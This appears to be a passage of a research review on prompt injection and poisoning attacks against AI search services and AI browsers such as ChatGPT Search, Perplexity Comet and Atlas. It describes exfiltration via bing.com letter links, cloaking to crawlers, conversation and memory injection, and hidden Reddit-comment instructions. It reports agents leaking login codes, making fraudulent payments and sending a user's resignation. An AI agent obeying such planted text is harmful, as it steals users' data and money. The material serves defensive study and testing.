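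Pasting in an address often made the result worse. Of 49 addresses that Grok had shown only among its sources, 48 moved into the answer, with or without a warning, when the researchers asked about them directly. Some of this is inevitable, since an answer about a page normally cites it. More worrying, some services seldom warned the user. Every Kimi answer about an address it could open was classed as main risk. A user who asks such a service about a doubtful link from its own source list may therefore get a summary and no warning.

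### Comparison with ordinary search engines

The later version of the study adds a comparison with Google and Bing. Luo and colleagues generated 20 new keyword lists and 20 matching questions, in six languages, from sites collected between January and May 2025. Even with safe search on, Google and Bing both returned malicious addresses for more of the 40 queries than any AI service did.

This comparison favours the AI services in two ways. The researchers counted every link on a search engine's first page but only the links in an AI service's main answer, not those in its source list. They had also told the AI companies about the malicious addresses from the first test, and the companies had started to respond. Luo and colleagues say in their conference slides that the services became safer than ordinary search after this contact. The result may therefore reflect how well the companies respond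 to a warning more than how safe their products were at launch.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) gives a much lower figure from a broader count. Of 125,555 different domains that search engines returned, 439 (about 0.35%) were labelled malicious. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 47%, which counts answers, because it counts each domain once however often it appears. Still, the gap suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on whether a study starts from known malicious sites. The malicious domains also appeared for innocuous topics. Different engines tended to return the same malicious domains for the same query, so a shared blocklist could protect several services.

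### Two fake websites

Luo and colleagues also built fake websites, without any search engine optimisation, and asked Perplexity about them using eight different model settings. The first site was for a made-up cryptocurrency platform. Its documentation included sample code that sent the programmer's private key to the platform's server, much as the fake Solana interface did in the $2,500 theft. In all eight settings, Perplexity copied the code into its answer, explained where to insert the key and gave no warning.

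This attack is hard to detect from the code alone, because legitimate documentation also includes code that sends a key to the provider's server. A careful person might have noticed that no other website mentioned the platform, even though the site claimed over a million active users. They would certainly have noticed the large image on every page stating that the site was a demonstration for testing. The answers left out this notice, possibly because the service read only the page's text.

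For the second case, the researchers invented a subject and built an "official" website about it. About three weeks later, they published an imitation that called itself official, changed some facts and claimed the original was untrustworthy. Perplexity treated the imitation as the authentic site and warned users about the original in all eight settings. It used content from the original in only two of them.

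All eight models were tested on one platform and presumably relied on the same index, so the results are much more informative about the models than about other services. Because the subjects were invented, the service also had no established source to consult. The results are therefore most relevant to new products, new companies and breaking news, where a service has to judge an unfamiliar site with little to compare it against. According to the conference slides, the fake documentation still worked when the researchers presented the study in August 2025, although the services had improved at handling known malicious sites.

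### Steering the choice between competitors

An attacker can also use a page to sell a product. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, had already demonstrated this on live services and reported it to the affected companies in March 2024. They published 50 pages about made-up cameras, books and news on their laboratory's website, and in some of them they hid instructions for the model to recommend a particular product. They then asked Bing Copilot to choose between a made-up camera and real ones from Nikon or Fujifilm.

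| Product | Recommended before the attack | Recommended after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up camera | 34.0% | 59.4% |
| Real camera | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The real camera lost no recommendations because an answer could recommend more than one product. When both cameras were fictional, the one with the hidden text became 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other.

The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the service to search their website. They did this partly to avoid polluting other people's results, and they acknowledge that real users rarely phrase questions this way. The experiment used a commercial generator, but the pages didn't have to compete for a place in the results, so it is closer to a frozen-context test than it first appears.

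A second experiment came closer to an end-to-end test. The laboratory's main website and GitHub page already ranked in the top five results for the laboratory's name. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source on their work, then asked AI search services about the laboratory without mentioning GitHub. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim. Copilot and Perplexity often stopped citing the main website, although it ranked first in an ordinary search. The fake official site in the later study used the same tactic of discrediting a competitor.

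Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when several sellers attack at once. With four competing products, each seller gained by adding an attack, whatever the others did. But when they all attacked, they were all recommended less often than if none had. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary businesses therefore have a reason to plant instructions even if they would prefer that nobody did.

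Microsoft added protections after receiving the researchers' report, so the 59.4% applies to an earlier version of the product. Any measurement of a live service can go out of date in this way.

### What an outsider can observe

Testers can learn more if they run the website themselves. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers asked AI services about pages on two sites they controlled. They could change a page, plant a code in it, make the server fail, and read every request in the server's log. This let them connect a change in the answer to a change on the page. On other people's websites they could see only the answer, and could repeat only their tests of how services handle different file types and how out of date their answers are.

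The work is also slow. Luo and colleagues recorded and labelled the addresses by hand because the services had no suitable programming interface. They did this within five days of collecting the data because phishing sites disappear quickly. If three reviewers couldn't decide whether an address was malicious, it counted as harmless, which would tend to lower the measured risk. Dong and colleagues point out that testing with purpose-built queries can be expensive and cover few kinds of risk.

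### The cost of false alarms

Luo and colleagues built a defence that a user could run outside the service. An agent based on GPT-4.1 reads the finished answer, checks each cited address with a detector and adds warnings or safer alternatives. They tested it on 46 main-risk answers with three detectors, and also with a prompt and no detector. They tested the detectors separately on 204 addresses, 83 malicious and 121 harmless.

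| Method | Main-risk answers given a warning | Harmless addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 17 of 46 (37.0%) | Not applicable |
| PhishLLM, an existing phishing detector | 12 of 46 (26.1%) | 7 of 121 (5.8%) |
| XGBoost, a classifier using features of the address | 46 of 46 (100%) | 83 of 121 (68.6%) |
| HtmlLLM, a model that reads the address and page code | 36 of 46 (78.3%) | 13 of 121 (10.7%) |

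XGBoost caught every risky answer because it flagged most addresses of any kind. HtmlLLM is the more useful detector, and it improves on the defence in the paper's earlier version, which dealt with about 83% of high-risk answers but flagged 34.42% of harmless addresses. The newer test used answers collected in 2025, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

The published paper's abstract calls the 10.7% "only a minor cost". That seems fair for a single address, especially as the defence keeps the original answer and sometimes corrects the detector's mistakes. But by the calculation used for SearchInject's filter, about two-thirds of answers citing ten harmless sites would carry at least one false warning if the errors were independent and uncorrected. If 0.35% of domains were malicious, as in the broader count, HtmlLLM would raise roughly 38 false alarms for every correct one.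 Users who saw that many false alarms would probably start ignoring the warnings.

Luo and colleagues argue that a few false alarms do little harm because other good sources remain. This is true for a popular question with dozens of good pages, but much less so for a question about a rare weed, where the wrongly flagged page may be the only one with the answer. HtmlLLM's instructions treat a known brand name on free web hosting as a strong warning sign when the page offers logins or downloads. Criminals often use such hosting, but so do small open-source projects with legitimate downloads.

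### How many pages contain planted instructions

Studies of live services show how those services treat bad pages but not how many such pages exist. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

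Many of the injections were pranks, such as telling the model to change its tone. Some website owners asked AI tools to add useful context to a summary. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses planted text to get AI assistants to recommend them, and at least one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The malicious injections were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most were crude.

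Google found that injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no underlying counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google categorizes search manipulation separately, so the 32% excludes the injections most likely to distort an AI search answer, and Google gives no growth rate for those.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive (1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts) for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so a single website owner's decision could add hundreds of pages to the total.

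More than half of the 27,860 initial matches weren't attacks. Google had the same problem, as most of its simple matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles. A search service that blocked every page with a matching phrase would therefore remove much of the best information about prompt injection.

Website operators had planted 80.6% of the confirmed injections on their own sites. Contributors such as employers posting job advertisements accounted for 17.6%, and ordinary users' comments for 1.8%. The aims also differed from those in most laboratory studies. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which included results from two other internet scanners, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The most common template was a request for random numbers. One website had a more relevant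 attack on 540 pages, with instructions for models to treat the site as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other.

Nearly 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends along with a page. These would not reach the model in a service that passes it only the page's text. Other injections would reach the model, but it would not follow them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarize pages containing real injections. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when the page arrived as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by changing how it converts pages, without retraining the model.

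Both scans looked for known phrases, so an attacker who used unusual wording could escape them. They also can't count pages that mislead a model with false claims alone, a method that worked better than planted instructions in SafeSearch and SearchGEO. The figure of eight pages per million covers only recognisable instructions, so the number of pages that could mislead an AI search service may be far higher.

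### Attacks already in use

Criminals have started to target agents that can spend money. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found a page that specified a complete PayPal transaction and instructed AI agents to carry it out. Another page contained instructions meant to steer an agent's payments to a donation link. A third attack appeared on many sites and seemed designed to find out which AI systems were vulnerable.

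Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. But people can copy popular text without working together, so reuse alone is weak evidence of organisation.

By July 2026, another security company, Zscaler, had found two campaigns of more deliberate attacks, which Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results and then hid instructions where a human visitor wouldn't see them, a combination that a frozen-context test misses. One page imitated the documentation for a programming library and told AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency.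 The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it first as the authoritative site.

Zscaler tested an agent on these pages with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did once Zscaler supplied the genuine site. This supports the view that the fake sites on Perplexity succeeded partly because the service had nothing reliable to compare them with. But Zscaler ran the tests in a sandbox with its own agent, so they don't show that any commercial service found these pages or that any user lost money.

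Businesses that aren't trying to steal anything also plant prompts. Microsoft found 31 companies doing so through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the assistant receives the prompt as if the user had written it. This route differs from a retrieval-time attack, so a test that only plants text in search results would miss it.

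## Weaknesses reported soon after launch: ChatGPT Search, Comet and Atlas

Case reports are the main evidence that AI search services have had serious weaknesses soon after release. Each describes a single theft or demonstration, often with screenshots or a video. Scans of the web count hostile pages but rarely trace their effects on users of a real product, as case reports do.

ChatGPT Search has the fullest record of the three. According to *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), OpenAI opened it to Plus and Team subscribers and people on a waiting list on 31 October 2024. OpenAI extended access to all logged-in users on 16 December and dropped the requirement to sign up on 5 February 2025. The product used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained further for search, and it drew results from outside search providers and OpenAI's content partners.

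### A theft three weeks after launch

On 21 November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported the previously mentioned $2,500 theft through a fake Solana interface. The malicious code was part of a bot he was building with ChatGPT to advertise his tokens on a trading platform, according to heise online's news report *ChatGPT*.

People disagreed about how the code got into ChatGPT's answer. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, warned of "AI code poisoning", in which criminals plant malicious code in a model's training data. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, so ChatGPT had apparently run a search. The dates support the editor, because Yu said the fake interface's domain was two months old, and Luo and colleagues give GPT-4's knowledge cutoff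 as October 2023, almost a year before the domain existed.

The code almost certainly came from a search, so a test of the model with search switched off would have missed it. Such a test might have found the code if it had been in the training data. The page containing the code could have gone online the day after testing ended.

The retriever and reranker let through a page that promoted a very new domain, and the generator copied code from that page. Neither news report mentions any instruction to the model, so a test that counts only whether the model obeys planted instructions would have missed the problem. A frozen-context test could have exposed it, but only if the testers had included plausible documentation written to deceive, as Luo and colleagues later did with Perplexity.

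heise online also blames the trader, who gave away his private key, the secret that controls a wallet, and used his main wallet instead of a test account. The code even had a comment marking the data it would send. An experienced programmer would probably have noticed, but people who ask an AI search service to write their code are often not experienced programmers. The trader reported the conversation to OpenAI and the code to GitHub, which quickly removed it. Neither report describes a change to ChatGPT Search itself.

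The security company Sophos describes a similar theft, which its analysts reconstructed from a user's browser history. The user went from a ChatGPT search to a fake copy of a wallet's set-up page and entered the wallet's credentials there. The theft left no malware, blocked connection or clear security alert, so other victims may never learn that a search result was the cause. This makes it hard to estimate how common such thefts are.

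In December 2024, a British newspaper tested ChatGPT Search on a fake review page for a camera. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, a hidden request for a positive verdict overrode the page's negative reviews. Techzine's *ChatGPT search highly susceptible to manipulation* reports that OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The testers gave ChatGPT the page themselves, so the retriever and reranker were not involved, and a frozen-context test of the model could have exposed the same weakness.

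### From a niche website to an ordinary answer

The security company Tenable went further and got its page into the search results. *HackedGPT*, which Tenable published on 5 November 2025, describes seven weaknesses and techniques. The company had reported the earliest of these to OpenAI within six weeks of the search launch. Most of the work used GPT-4o.

The researchers built websites on subjects so narrow that their pages would have little competition. One site had humorous information about their own team under an invented name. When they asked about the team without giving the site's address, ChatGPT found the site and used it as a source.

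The researchers then had to add an instruction without losing the site's place in the index. A page containing only a planted instruction was much less likely to get into Bing's index, which ChatGPT partly relied on. They therefore used cloaking, as Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* explains. Their server recognised OpenAI's crawler by the identifying details in its requests and sent it the page with the instruction, while Bing and human visitors received a harmless page. Once OpenAI's crawler had indexed the change, an ordinary question about the team made ChatGPT print the researchers' success message.

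Tenable tested a commercial service end to end and showed that cloaking could work through a real crawler and index, with a question that a user might ask. In earlier experiments, Nestaas and colleagues had told Bing Copilot to search their website for their camera test, and Zychlinski had tried cloaking only on a coding tool.

The question was still easy to attack because no genuine page about the invented team existed. In laboratory tests, planted text has worked best when the genuine documents matched the question poorly. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about questions on new companies and obscure products, but weak evidence about well-covered subjects such as lawn care. Tenable suggests that an attacker could use search engine optimisation to compete on subjects with more coverage, but doesn't report trying it.

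ChatGPT first receives a list of sites with short extracts, and it may not open any of the pages if the extracts answer the question. A tester who records only whether the planted site appeared in the results would therefore overestimate how often the model read the full page.

### How the browsing model passed instructions to the main model

OpenAI had tried to limit the damage a hostile page could do. ChatGPT opened web pages through a separate, less capable model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT after OpenAI's search prototype. This model couldn't see the user's saved memories or the rest of the conversation. In Tenable's example, it ignored a saved memory asking for emojis in every response.

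The isolation was a sensible precaution because a hostile page that took control of the browsing model would find no private data there to steal. The researchers describe the browsing model as extremely susceptible to planted instructions, but they give no success rate.

The flaw was in how the browsing model's report reached the main model. ChatGPT sometimes showed the report to the user unchanged and sometimes rewrote it. The researchers' page made the browsing model end its report with new instructions for the main model. When the user sent another message, the main model reread the conversation, including the instructions in what looked like its own earlier reply, and followed them. The researchers call this Conversation Injection.

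OpenAI had trained the model to rank third-party text below the user's requests, but this may have helped little here because the conversation no longer identified the text as coming from a third party. The attack also took effect only after the user sent a second message, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed it.

Testing either model alone could also have given false reassurance. A test of the browsing model would have shown that it followed instructions on web pages, but a developer could reasonably have accepted this because the model had no access to private data. A test of the main model with hostile web pages would not have reproduced the attack, in which the hostile text appeared in the model's own previous reply. The laboratory agents that Chang and colleagues tested had a similar problem when one agent passed a request to another without the email that had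 prompted the request.

An attentive user might have noticed strange instructions at the end of a summary, so the researchers used a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks. The website hid part of the text, but the main model still received it. This was an ordinary software fault in the website's display code, which a model test would not include.

### How links to Bing got past the link check

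To steal data, the attacker also needed a way to get it out of ChatGPT. The usual method is to have the app load an image or link whose address contains the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written by a researcher who had reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023, describes the early fixes. Microsoft generally stopped images from loading in Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI added a link check, url_safe, that December, but at first left it out of some places, including its Mac and iPhone apps.

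ChatGPT's url_safe check examined a link's domain, other parts of its address and the conversation, and removed links it classified as unsafe. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always allowed links to bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the listed sites. Anyone whose site was in Bing's index therefore had a bing.com link that passed the check and led to their site.

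These forwarding links are fixed, so the researchers could not add stolen text to them. Instead, they got Bing to index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word by displaying the links for its letters in order (five for "Hello"), and the attacker could read the word from the requests that arrived.

The allow list was at fault, and a tester could have found this without running a language model, by giving the check a forwarding link and seeing whether the check followed it to its destination. Testing the model alone could show how often it tried to leak data, but not whether the product would block those attempts.

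OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company no longer considers a list of trusted sites sufficient, partly because of forwarding links. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in a separate index of public pages. The crawler that builds this index has no access to users' conversations, so an address the model made up to carry private data shouldn't be there. If the address isn't in the index, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning.

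Embrace The Red dates the stronger check to around August 2025 and calls it a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The one-page-per-letter method can still work because an established blog may already have the 36 indexed pages needed for the letters and digits. The researcher suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make longer words harder to spell out. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

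OpenAI says the new check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions. A page that falsely calls a weedkiller safe for pets can pass because its address contains nothing private.

### Making the attack last

Instructions planted in a conversation normally stop working when the conversation ends, but ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, could carry them into later ones. The service added saved memories to the main model's standing instructions in every new conversation, and the model could save a memory without the user explicitly asking.

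Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the browsing model could get the main model to save a hostile memory and reveal existing ones. In the later demonstration, the planted memory contained an instruction to leak private information in every response. The leak would continue even if the user closed the conversation and returned days later. ChatGPT displayed a short notice that it had updated its memory, so a careful user had some chance of noticing.

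Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated this risk in February 2023, almost two years earlier, with an attack that saved itself in a test application's notes. ChatGPT was vulnerable partly because its main model followed the injected instructions and partly because a permission let text from the web cause a lasting change without the user's approval.

The table shows which part of the service failed at each step and whether testing the model alone could have exposed the fault.

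| Step | Component at fault | Could a model-only test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT finds the niche site | Retriever and reranker | No, because the test skips the search |
| OpenAI's crawler gets a different page from Bing | Crawler | No, because the test uses no web server |
| The browsing model follows the page | Browsing model | Yes |
| The main model follows the browsing model's report | Connection between the two models | Only with both models and a second user message |
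| The user can't see the instructions | Website's display code | No |
| Links to Bing carry out the data | Allow list in the link check | No |
| ChatGPT saves a hostile memory | Main model and memory permissions | Partly, if the test includes a memory tool |

An ordinary frozen-context test would clearly have exposed only one of these faults, the browsing model's tendency to follow instructions in web pages, and OpenAI had isolated that model to make the fault tolerable. Rating the faults separately can also be misleading. Tenable rated the search, link-check and memory flaws as medium risks in three separate advisories, but an attacker who combined them could steal data repeatedly.

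The evidence for GPT-5 is narrower than for GPT-4o. Tenable describes four attack chains and shows three of them working on GPT-5: a phishing link from a blog comment, a data leak from a blog comment, and the search attack. It shows the memory attack only on GPT-4o. In its summary, Tenable says the vulnerabilities were present in GPT-5, which goes somewhat further than these demonstrations. Tenable gives no dates for the GPT-5 tests, so they don't show whether the Bing method still worked against the stronger link check.

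The search attack began with an ordinary question and changed the answer, while the leak began when the user asked for a summary of a blog post on which the attacker had left a comment. It seems possible to combine the two so that an ordinary search leads to stolen data, but the company doesn't describe a test that did this from start to finish.

OpenAI had fixed only some of these problems by the time of the November report. In a related attack, a link opened ChatGPT and submitted a prompt as soon as the user clicked. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) rates this a high risk and adds that the prompt could tell ChatGPT to summarise a hostile page, which would make the attack harder to notice. By July 2025, OpenAI had improved the link check and added protections against automatic submission.

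### Comet and the comment on Reddit

In an AI browser, the user often chooses the page the model reads, so an attacker's page may not need to appear in the search results. Perplexity's Comet, released in 2025, has an assistant that can summarise the current page and operate the browser. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave examined Comet while their company was building a similar assistant. In *Agentic Browser Security*, they report that Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request.

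Their demonstration put the instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When the user asked for a summary of the page with a single click, Comet's assistant followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It then opened the user's Gmail, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

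Browsers have long had rules to stop one website from reading another's data. These rules didn't help because the assistant acted as the user, with access to every account the user was logged in to.

A frozen-context test with simulated browser tools could have shown that the model would follow the instructions in the comment. But the damage also depended on how Comet assembled the context and on its permission to use Gmail when the user had asked for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the user's instructions from webpage content, checking each proposed action against the user's request, and asking the user before sensitive actions. They also argue that an assistant doesn't need access to email to summarise a discussion.

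The Reddit comment, like the blog comments in Tenable's tests, let the attacker use a page that already had readers. A test that plants hostile text only on new websites would miss this kind of attack, as would a filter that trusts well-known domains.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix within two days, but Brave's retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. A retest that only repeats the original demonstration can miss close variations of the attack that still work.

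*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by Chaikin and Sahib on 21 October 2025, described another flaw in Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers put instructions in an image, using colours that people could barely distinguish from the background, and the assistant still extracted and followed them. They suspected that text-recognition software had extracted the instructions but couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. The way Comet converted the page was therefore at least partly at fault. A test that gave the model ordinary text would have missed the problem, but one using images might have found it.

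The same post covers Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones, so a test limited to hidden text would have made it look safer than it was. It also sent a page's contents to its model when the user had only asked it to open the page, which a test that always began with a request for a summary would have missed.

Brave had told Perplexity about the screenshot flaw on 1 October and Fellou about its flaw on 20 August. The post lists no fixes for either, and Willison (2025) wrote on the day of publication that it was unclear whether the companies had made any. Brave also found a similar flaw in another browser, Opera Neon, which it published later at the vendor's request.

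Brave competes with these companies, so it had a commercial reason to publicise their failures. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but this is his own account. The first Comet finding has better support, because Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it.

### Atlas in its first week

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, the same day as Brave's second post. Two days later, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported that several people had already posted attacks on Atlas to social media.

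One attack reported against Atlas targeted the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. If the Atlas agent clicked a web page button with a hidden copying action, the button could replace the clipboard's contents with a malicious link. The user might later paste the link, arrive at a fake login page, and enter a password and a security code.

Nolan groups this with prompt injection, but the button's code does the copying, so the model doesn't have to follow any planted instruction. A model with a perfect score on prompt-injection tests could still click the button. The fault was that the browser let a page write to the clipboard when the agent clicked, and exposing it requires a real browser with a working clipboard.

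News coverage can make the early evidence against Atlas look stronger than it was. Nolan mentions Brave's post in the same article because it came out hours after the launch, but that post described attacks on Comet and Fellou. The evidence on Atlas was short demonstrations by users, and Nolan doesn't say how many attempts they made or whether anyone independently repeated the attacks.

OpenAI responded by referring to the post in which Dane Stuckey, its security chief, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Besides the testing and Watch Mode described earlier, Stuckey pointed to systems for quickly detecting and blocking new attack campaigns. He also recommended a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

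Willison welcomed both measures. OpenAI can monitor attacks across all its users, so a new method may work only briefly, although its first victims would still be unprotected. Logged-out mode could prevent an attack like the one on Comet because the agent would have no email account to read. His main objection was that logged-in mode leaves users to judge which sites and tasks are safe, which he thought was an unfair burden on almost anyone.

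Logged-out mode gives less protection against a search service's main risk, which is manipulated answers. Stuckey's examples of what an attacker might want include biasing the agent's opinion while it shops, which doesn't require access to an account. A user who asks a logged-out agent to choose a weedkiller can still get the product the attacker wants recommended.

### From "unsolved" to "unlikely to ever be fully solved"

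Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that targeted the browser agent and, like GPT-Red, learned from its own successes and failures. According to ITPro, when OpenAI retrained the agent, it prioritized the attacks that were working at the time.

One attack planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user gave the agent a routine task that involved drafting an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI trained the latest version of Atlas against such attacks.

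OpenAI says it had been working on such defences since long before the launch, according to CyberScoop. The company therefore knew about the general problem, and simple neglect doesn't explain why outsiders could still find weaknesses within two days.

OpenAI's public statements also became more pessimistic. In October, Stuckey had called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that this raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely across the open web. David C had reached a similar conclusion that month from the way language models process text.

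Even if prompt injection can't be fully solved, developers can measure how often attacks succeed and limit the damage they do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this approach. The company looks for combinations of a source, through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. For example, a web page is a source, and loading a link that contains private data is a sink. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. If it doesn't, the link check either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

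In the same post, OpenAI says filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one becomes as hard as recognising a lie. False product reviews are hard to detect for the same reason.

### Failures that nobody reports

Case reports usually describe attacks that worked and leave out failed attempts. OpenAI gives a 50% success rate for one email attack, but none of the Tenable, Brave or early Atlas demonstrations includes a success rate.

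This omission can hide large differences in how often attacks work. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a video of one success would look the same as a video of an attack that always works. An attacker who can reach many users could realistically make repeated attempts, but one user's risk in one search would be much lower with the first attack than with the second.

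The number of attempts matters less when ordinary software is at fault. ChatGPT's link check always allowed bing.com, so one working example was enough to establish the flaw, and the same is true of the display bug. But whether a model follows a planted instruction can vary between attempts, and whether a page gets retrieved depends on the question and the competing pages. In both cases, one success shows that a failure is possible but gives almost no indication of how often it happens.

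Case reports are also a poor way to compare products. Tenable's reports cover only ChatGPT. Brave looked at another agent, Nanobrowser, before publishing its first Comet findings, but those findings include no result for it. Nanobrowser may have resisted the attacks, or Brave may have tested it less thoroughly. Similarly, a product with no published flaws may be safer than Comet, or researchers may have studied it less.

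To compare the products fairly, testers would need to try the same attacks the same number of times on each one, at about the same time, and publish the failed attempts too. The reports also can't rank the products that people use now, because ChatGPT Search, Comet and Atlas launched in 2024 and 2025, and developers have since changed the models and safeguards.

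## Why outsiders find weaknesses within days, and what testing after release misses

Outsiders may find a weakness quickly because they make far more attempts than the developer did, or because they try a kind of attack that the developer never tested. The developer can close much of the gap in attempts by running more tests, but repeating the same tests won't reveal a weakness to a kind of attack they don't include.

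### How many attempts it takes

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and someone makes n attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, a developer who runs 300 tests has about a 74% chance of finding nothing. Outsiders who make 10,000 tries will almost certainly find it.

| How often the attack works | Chance of finding it in 300 attempts | Chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts |
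|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% |

A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If n tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be almost 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, the limit is about 2.3%.

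Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works every time and the others never do. A developer who tries 30 attacks ten times each runs 300 tests but has a 97% chance of finding nothing, because repeating a failed attack adds no information. Outsiders' attempts overlap too, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent ones. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate vulnerability reports as in 2023, as researchers increasingly use AI agents to find flaws and write the reports.

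A developer can partly make up for a small test by estimating the probability of rare failures instead of waiting for one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each test query would produce a bad response, such as helping a user make dangerous chemicals. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For a search service, each query would have to include the fetched pages, and the forecast would cover only pages like those in the sample.

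### When the test set leaves out the attack

The flaw in ChatGPT's link check, ChatGPT's display bug and the clipboard attack on Atlas all fit the second explanation, because OpenAI could have run any number of prompt-injection tests on the model without finding any of the three.

The fake Solana interface also fits this explanation fairly well, because the OpenAI injection tests described earlier don't cover pages that deceive a model without instructing it. The takeover of a Perplexity account through Comet could fit either explanation, depending on whether Perplexity had tested the assistant with hostile comments and access to a user's email.

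Some weaknesses that outsiders find quickly were already known to the developer. OpenAI measured a 33% success rate for one kind of data theft from ChatGPT agent. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The measured rate excludes the product's other defences, but two days still seems like plenty of time for outsiders to break a similar product. Nolan reports that researchers manipulated Atlas with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, a kind of attack that OpenAI had studied for years.

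On balance, kinds of attack that testing left out explain the best-documented cases better than the number of attempts does. These cases aren't a fair sample, though, because researchers have more to publish when they discover a new route into a product than when they repeat a known attack until it works. Failures caused by repeated attempts are probably more common than published reports suggest.

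### Conditions that exist only after release

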